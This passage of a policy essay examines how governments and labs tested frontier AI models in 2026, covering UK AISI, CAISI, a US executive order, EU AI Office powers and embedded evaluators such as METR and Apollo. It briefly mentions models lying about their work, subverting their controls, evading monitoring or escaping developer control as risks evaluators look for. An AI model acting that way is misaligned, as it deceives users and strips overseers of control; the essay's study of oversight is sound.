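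Days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat. There is a good case for this view. OpenAI also held back a model without any agreement with its rivals, and it fixed the September fault and resumed training within about two weeks. Companies lose customers when their products misbehave, so they have their own reasons to be careful. A joint slowdown would also delay tools that help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and an agreement among the largest companies could protect them from smaller competitors.

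People who favour a slowdown can accept most of this and still doubt that it covers the worst risks. Customers notice an assistant that lies about its work, but they may not notice, or care, that the same assistant would help a stranger attack a hospital. The faults companies repaired in 2026 were also ones somebody had detected, and others may have gone unnoticed. The two sides could test their disagreement by asking companies to state in advance which result would make them hold back a profitable model, and for how long.

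OpenAI has since moved closer to Amodei's position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary published on 1 December, describes a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough.

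To help measure progress, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Like training compute, it could miss improvements that developers make after training. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be and what a company would have to do to pass it.

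## How have governments built the ability to test frontier models?

If developers agree on shared limits for AI abilities, as OpenAI has proposed, someone other than the developers should check which models have reached them. Three public bodies could do this: UK AISI, CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. UK AISI has the most money for testing but no legal powers. CAISI is in the United States, where most frontier models are made, but it has a tiny staff and no settled role. The AI Office can demand access to a model and fine its developer, but it has had these powers only since August 2026.

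### Money, staff and powers

An opinion article in Mint puts UK AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and says the British government granted it £240 million in 2025. The two figures are consistent if the grant covers between three and four years.

Estimates of CAISI's budget differ because only some count a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts $10 million from Congress in 2026 plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million. A November Associated Press report, published in Spanish by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, counts only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer therefore puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* puts CAISI's staff at roughly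 30 and UK AISI's at three times that.

Pay affects whom these bodies can hire. UK AISI advertised research posts at up to £145,000 in 2025, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier AI company. In the United States, a draft bill would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office.

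| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, according to Mint | About $15 million in 2026 according to Transformer; $10 million a year according to Independent en Español | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Three times CAISI's in 2026 according to Gold, so about 90 | Roughly 30 in 2026 according to Gold | About 140 planned in 2024, for all its work |
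| Pay | Up to £145,000 advertised for research posts in 2025 | Federal scale | Commission scale |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can require information, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
| Publication | Publishes many of its findings | Stopped publishing evaluations in June 2026 | Must list the models with systemic risk; keeps trade secrets confidential |
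| Answers to | The AI minister, in the prime minister's department since July 2026 | The Commerce Department, through its standards institute | The European Commission |

The staff figures are hard to compare because only some of the AI Office's people supervise frontier models. The office also promotes AI research and supports European companies.

### Britain relies on voluntary access

The British government staffed its institute quickly by hiring people who had worked at the companies the institute would test. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and previously worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Former employees of these companies know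 how developers train models and where to look for flaws. They may also have friends there or hope to return, so the institute needs rules on conflicts of interest.

Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily. In return, a skilled team looks for flaws before release and has no power to punish developers for what it finds. This arrangement worked well for some of the most important models of 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Transformer reports that Anthropic's documentation for these models, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since the companies choose what to include and the White House had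 told CAISI to keep quiet.

Ministers also used the findings. Within about a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos, the UK government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. It cited the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had tested before. Companies that read the letter could improve their defences without waiting for a new law.

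The institute can't make a developer fix anything, however. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers. The government replied that it thought existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That may suit a medical chatbot, which has a medical regulator, but it leaves open how to handle a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

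Members of Parliament have also had trouble questioning the institute. On 7 September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting requested in July had only been confirmed that week.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. De Zoete told the committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

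Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models before UK access* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as its policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

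The request set only the order of the tests, but testing second could leave little time before a release. If American officials took a month to test a model due out in five weeks, British officials would have one week left. A developer could avoid this by letting both countries test at once, but the request ruled that out.

No published law required the companies to comply, but they had reason to, because a few months earlier the same government had used its export powers to stop Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. The United States and Britain had agreed to share research and model testing, but this did not prevent the request.

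On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position, so companies could again share models with the British before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither the companies nor Donald Trump's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about the *Telegraph* report. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption of testing.

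Narayan's announcement was weaker evidence of restored access than it sounded. Gemini 4 Argon is made by Google, which the reported request did not mention, and he did not name all the models his staff were testing. He had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. He said of Britain's position that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...", The Indian Express reports.

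### An American testing centre without a settled role

At the start of 2026, CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May it announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. According to Gold, the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

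In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him later that month and resigned after about three months. An official quoted in The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* said Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary". Arvind Raman, who had run CAISI's parent institute only since the end of June, also became CAISI's acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November.

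In June the administration also ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its public reports helped American researchers and companies. For example, the centre had compared Chinese models with American ones and found security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

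The centre had little influence when the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, imposed export controls that same month. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable because of concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed for Anthropic's models to become available again.

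Anthropic said the government had overreacted and had no basis in technical facts for its action. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because the evidence was never published. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to approved partners, and OpenAI objected. Both companies eventually released their models widely.

The administration's defenders told Gold that it was staying flexible because rules for such a fast-moving technology could soon be outdated. This is a reasonable argument against writing detailed tests into law. It is a less convincing reason to leave it unclear who runs the tests, which companies and agencies need to know however fast the technology changes.

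### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that had caused the trouble over CAISI's website. The order sets up a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities, which it calls "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as one.

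The review has three steps.

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. Officials test the model with classified benchmarks.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

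The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days before public release, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

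Classifying the benchmarks keeps developers from training a model to do well on the specific questions, and keeps attackers from learning which abilities officials fear most. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the threshold is sensible. A developer can't be sure its model is below the threshold without asking, and an official could raise the threshold for a favoured company without anyone noticing.

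The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the order's definition may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Since the definition depends on hacking ability, a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon without falling under the order. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires consultation with the commerce secretary through the head of CAISI's parent institute.

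The government had until 1 August to design the review. On 3 August an official confirmed that the design was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. Afterwards, companies were still unsure which models the review covered, according to Gold.

### The Super Intelligence Force

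On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force coordinates AI policy across the government and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so the report should appear in early 2027.

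Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects of the report, which include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation. The three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The force also planned to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government. On 9 October, days after its creation, it said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

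Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her objection is partly about durability, since a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. Creating the task force also did not settle who will do the technical work.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. If they are right, the people who test American models now answer to that office as well as to their official managers. Testers who find an awkward result might then face pressure without any record of it.

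### Should the security agencies run the tests?

An intelligence agency can test for dangers that other bodies can't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it. The NSA also knows which weaknesses in American systems matter most. If a model has found hundreds of unknown flaws in a widely used program, publishing the test report before anyone has fixed them could help attackers.

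Moving CAISI closer to the president or the security agencies could also give it more money and influence. The Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a successful company that its product is dangerous. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, which already has national security experts and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in testing.

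Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or bury results to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the security approach pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA would be poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly. Some people in the administration also told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff for the work, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate it.

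The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, which are dangerous but could help it break into foreign computers. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later overturned that designation, though a related case continued. A company in such a dispute may hesitate to give the department its next model, at least while doing so is voluntary.

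Security is another argument against putting everything in one place. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract attackers.

Budd's proposal to have the NSA and CAISI work together seems better than choosing between them. The NSA could test for hacking abilities that depend on classified knowledge, while CAISI tested for other dangers and published what it safely could. UK AISI already works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and still publishes a great deal. The order that stopped CAISI from publishing was therefore a political choice, since working more closely with intelligence agencies did not require it. A law requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with secret details removed, would make such an order harder to repeat.

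### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives on 10 November that would make reviews compulsory. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.

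The NSA would have 30 days to check the model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release the model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

This release by default protects companies from an agency that never finishes, whether because it is short of staff or because an official wants to punish a company without giving reasons. American law already uses similar deadlines. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can generally begin 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it, however long that takes. The bill would treat releasing a frontier model more like starting a small drug trial than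 like putting a drug on sale, although a released model can reach millions of people on its first day.

The deadline also makes safety depend on the size of the agency's staff. Suppose five developers submit models in the same week, each review takes 45 days, and the NSA has enough experts for two reviews at a time. It finishes two reviews on day 45, two on day 90 and the last on day 135. With a 60-day limit, three of the five models could be released before their reviews were complete. If models had to wait for a complete review, the last company would wait 135 days instead of 45 because the government hired too few people.

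Congress could reduce both problems by funding enough reviewers and letting the NSA review the most dangerous models first. If the agency missed a deadline, Congress could allow the model to be released only in stages, which would give the agency time to finish its review. The clock should stop while a developer fails to supply documents, because otherwise the developer could gain by delaying.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That may be true, but the bill gives most of the work to an agency with no public record of testing for biological dangers. The bill's list of weapons also omits other risks, so it would not require recommendations on a model's ability to automate AI research or escape its developer's control, though both OpenAI and Google DeepMind watch for these abilities.

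The bill will probably lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though Gottheimer or an ally could reintroduce it. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues report that the November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They add that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities.

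Other proposals would strengthen CAISI. A discussion draft from June would authorise $100 million for the centre, but House spending rules limited a related bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to $20 million, only about $5 million more than the centre has now. The bill would, however, write CAISI's duties into law, making them harder for a president to remove. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved its share of a larger AI package in July, and that no bill from the package had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

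### The European Union's legal powers

Unlike Britain, the European Union wrote its testing powers into law before it had much experience of testing. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. The duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring these duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

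The AI Office uses these powers in stages. It may hold an informal discussion with the developer before it requests anything, and it usually starts by requesting documents and information. A formal request has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company has followed the rules, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's software interface or by other technical means.

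The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Fines also apply if a company gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model, whereas British testers can't compel a developer to clarify a vague answer.

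The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects its members, who must have no ties to AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that a model should be classified as having systemic risk but has not been. The alert must name the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

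This gives scientists a formal way to prompt an investigation of a particular model, which members of the UN panel and of the group behind the International AI Safety Report lack. If the experts found that a model could evade its developer's monitoring, they could alert the Commission without waiting for their next annual report. But the Commission decides how to respond, and the law does not oblige it to investigate. If the panel published an alert, it would be harder to ignore, but publication could reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

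The Office's powers depend on the developer offering its model in the European Union. A company that gives a dangerous model only to American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, may not fall under the Act, even if thieves could steal the model and use it against European hospitals. The Commission also needs specialists to use these powers, and it competes for the same small group of them as the companies and the British government. Its right to appoint outside experts helps, as long as those experts don't also depend on the companies for work.

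The Commission has a conflict of interest too. It wants European companies to adopt AI quickly and build more of their own, and its AI Office works on these aims as well as on regulating models. Commissioners may hesitate to restrict a model that European businesses already rely on. The powers are only months old, so it is too early to know how the Commission would handle such a case.

### Which ingredients are fragile?

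Britain had the money and staff to test frontier models, and UK AISI had spent almost three years building relationships with American developers, but a single White House request in September cut off its access to their newest models. A British law requiring tests before release might help, but companies could respond by keeping a model out of Britain, which is a much smaller market than the European Union. An agreement with the US government on when British testers get access to a model would address the cause more directly, although the existing agreement between the two countries did not prevent the September request. Britain could also make itself harder to exclude by doing tests that American officials want and can't do themselves.

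The institute's independence is also less secure than its record suggests. It has no statutory basis, so a prime minister who disliked its findings could reorganise it or cut its budget, much as the White House sidelined CAISI. Being in the prime minister's department helps the institute only while the prime minister cares about its work.

In the United States, CAISI's weakest points have been its independence and its ability to hire and keep staff. Within a few months the White House removed a director, silenced the centre and kept it out of meetings, and none of this required a vote in Congress. Specialists can leave for much better-paid jobs if this becomes intolerable. In summer 2026 Transformer described Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety, while Gold later called him a former adviser to the centre. More money would help CAISI hire,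 but good researchers are unlikely to stay if they can't publish and don't know who their next director will be.

The American government was able to use export law to have Anthropic's models withdrawn, but it had no settled connection between that authority and the people who had done the testing. Both were in the Commerce Department, yet the argument took place largely among senior officials elsewhere. It could help to require a written assessment from the testers before the government restricts or clears a frontier model. Ministers could still overrule the testers, but they would have to explain why.

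The European Union has the most secure authority to test models, because no single national government can remove it by changing its mind. The EU is weaker in expertise and in willingness to use its powers. The Commission could show early on that it has both by thoroughly evaluating one leading model and publishing as much of the result as it can, even if it finds nothing wrong.

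## Who can check the assessments of companies and governments?

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA director sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. AI companies have the same problem when they test their own models against their own frameworks.

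### Why separate the standard, the test and the decision?

Assessing a model involves setting a standard for what it must not be able to do, testing whether it can do it, and deciding what happens next. An official who sets the standard and runs the test can move the pass mark after seeing an unwelcome score. A manager who runs the test and decides on the release may read an unclear score as a pass because customers are waiting. If different bodies do these jobs, each has to explain its work to the next, which leaves a record.

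The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Several of these centres already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that run the review. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. There are currently no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, so the Federation also wants CAISI's parent institute to publish some.

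This would make the assessors independent of the AI industry but less so of the government. The centres would check the NSA, which belongs to the department that appoints them and pays for much of their work. An assessor that often contradicted the agency might worry about its next contract. Sending each report to a congressional committee as well would make it harder to suppress.

Separation also takes time. Suppose an assessor needs ten of the order's 30 days to set up and run its own tests. The agencies then have 20 days for everything else, unless they ask the developer to wait longer. The Federation of American Scientists considers separation manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

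Each additional assessor also gives secrets another way to leak. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers still stole one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The benefit of a second assessment depends on whether the second assessor makes different mistakes from the first. An assessor who only reruns the NSA's tests will repeat any mistake in their design, so the research centres would need permission to examine the tests and write new ones.

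### Tests before release and reviews of company reports

In the most familiar outside check, a company gives an evaluator access to a model shortly before release. For example, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access through a software interface. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR evaluated how much the model might speed up AI research, but didn't check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model was aligned. Anthropic paid nothing for the work. *Featured Research* says METR doesn't accept compensation for such evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models.

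An evaluator can also review the argument in a company's risk report. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR had seen some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

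These reviews show that an evaluator can publicly contradict a company that controls its access, but not that the company has to do anything in response.

### Evaluators inside the company

After Amodei and Altman promised in September to bring evaluators inside their companies, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

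METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed.

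Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI chose four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task.

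- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

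Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and under the agreement Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

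Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

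The rules on conversations matter because employees often know which problems the official documents leave out. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can say if OpenAI declined to confirm it, as thezvi points out. This protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also lets the company make a worried employee's true account hard to use by not confirming it.

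In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who hear the story may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk.

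### Have the embedded evaluators reported anything?

METR's embedded team had started at Anthropic by mid-October. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report presented as that team's work. Transluce was due to start at OpenAI in early December, so its six weeks would run into January 2027. Apollo's four months run into the spring.

The best indication of what deep access can produce comes from a separate project, in which METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use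 of AI, but was very uncertain about that share. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

These figures matter for Anthropic's own policy, which counts AI research as automated if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast at the central estimate, just below the threshold, and about 2.6 times as fast at the top of the range, well above it. Anyone trying to determine which is closer to the truth would need the underlying evidence.

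Most of that evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where experts might disagree.

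ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead. Anthropic could address both concerns by letting a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR.

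### The White House Accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons.
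2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and the accord doesn't stop them from choosing the auditor and making the final decision. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". CNBC notes that it is still unclear who will fund the auditors, how much they will see and whom they will report to.

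| Arrangement | What the checker may see | Who pays the checker | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for ten business days | Nobody | Anthropic could edit the summary, METR approved it |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see, with exceptions | METR says it takes no payment for such work | METR, subject to redactions |
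| Transluce inside OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and records | Nobody, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Left open | Left open | Left open; the board committee receives the report |

There is a reasonable case for keeping audits voluntary for now, because a law that prescribed today's tests could force companies to spend money on results that mean little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, who says people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. But a law could, without prescribing any test, settle who picks the auditor, who pays and who may publish the findings.

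Some states have started to legislate on AI auditing. In October 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a process for validating AI auditors. This should make it easier to identify qualified ones. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would include independent evaluation.

### Do paid auditors tell the truth?

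The Indian state of Gujarat already had validated auditors and compulsory annual audits, but the system worked badly. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified firm to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would have cost at most plants, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

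Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different audit system over two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. A randomly chosen half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
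2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

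The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted. The auditors could not punish plants themselves, but their reports mattered because the regulator could use them to impose penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

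### What the AI schemes have and lack

None of the AI schemes assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. An evaluator who expects to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay them.

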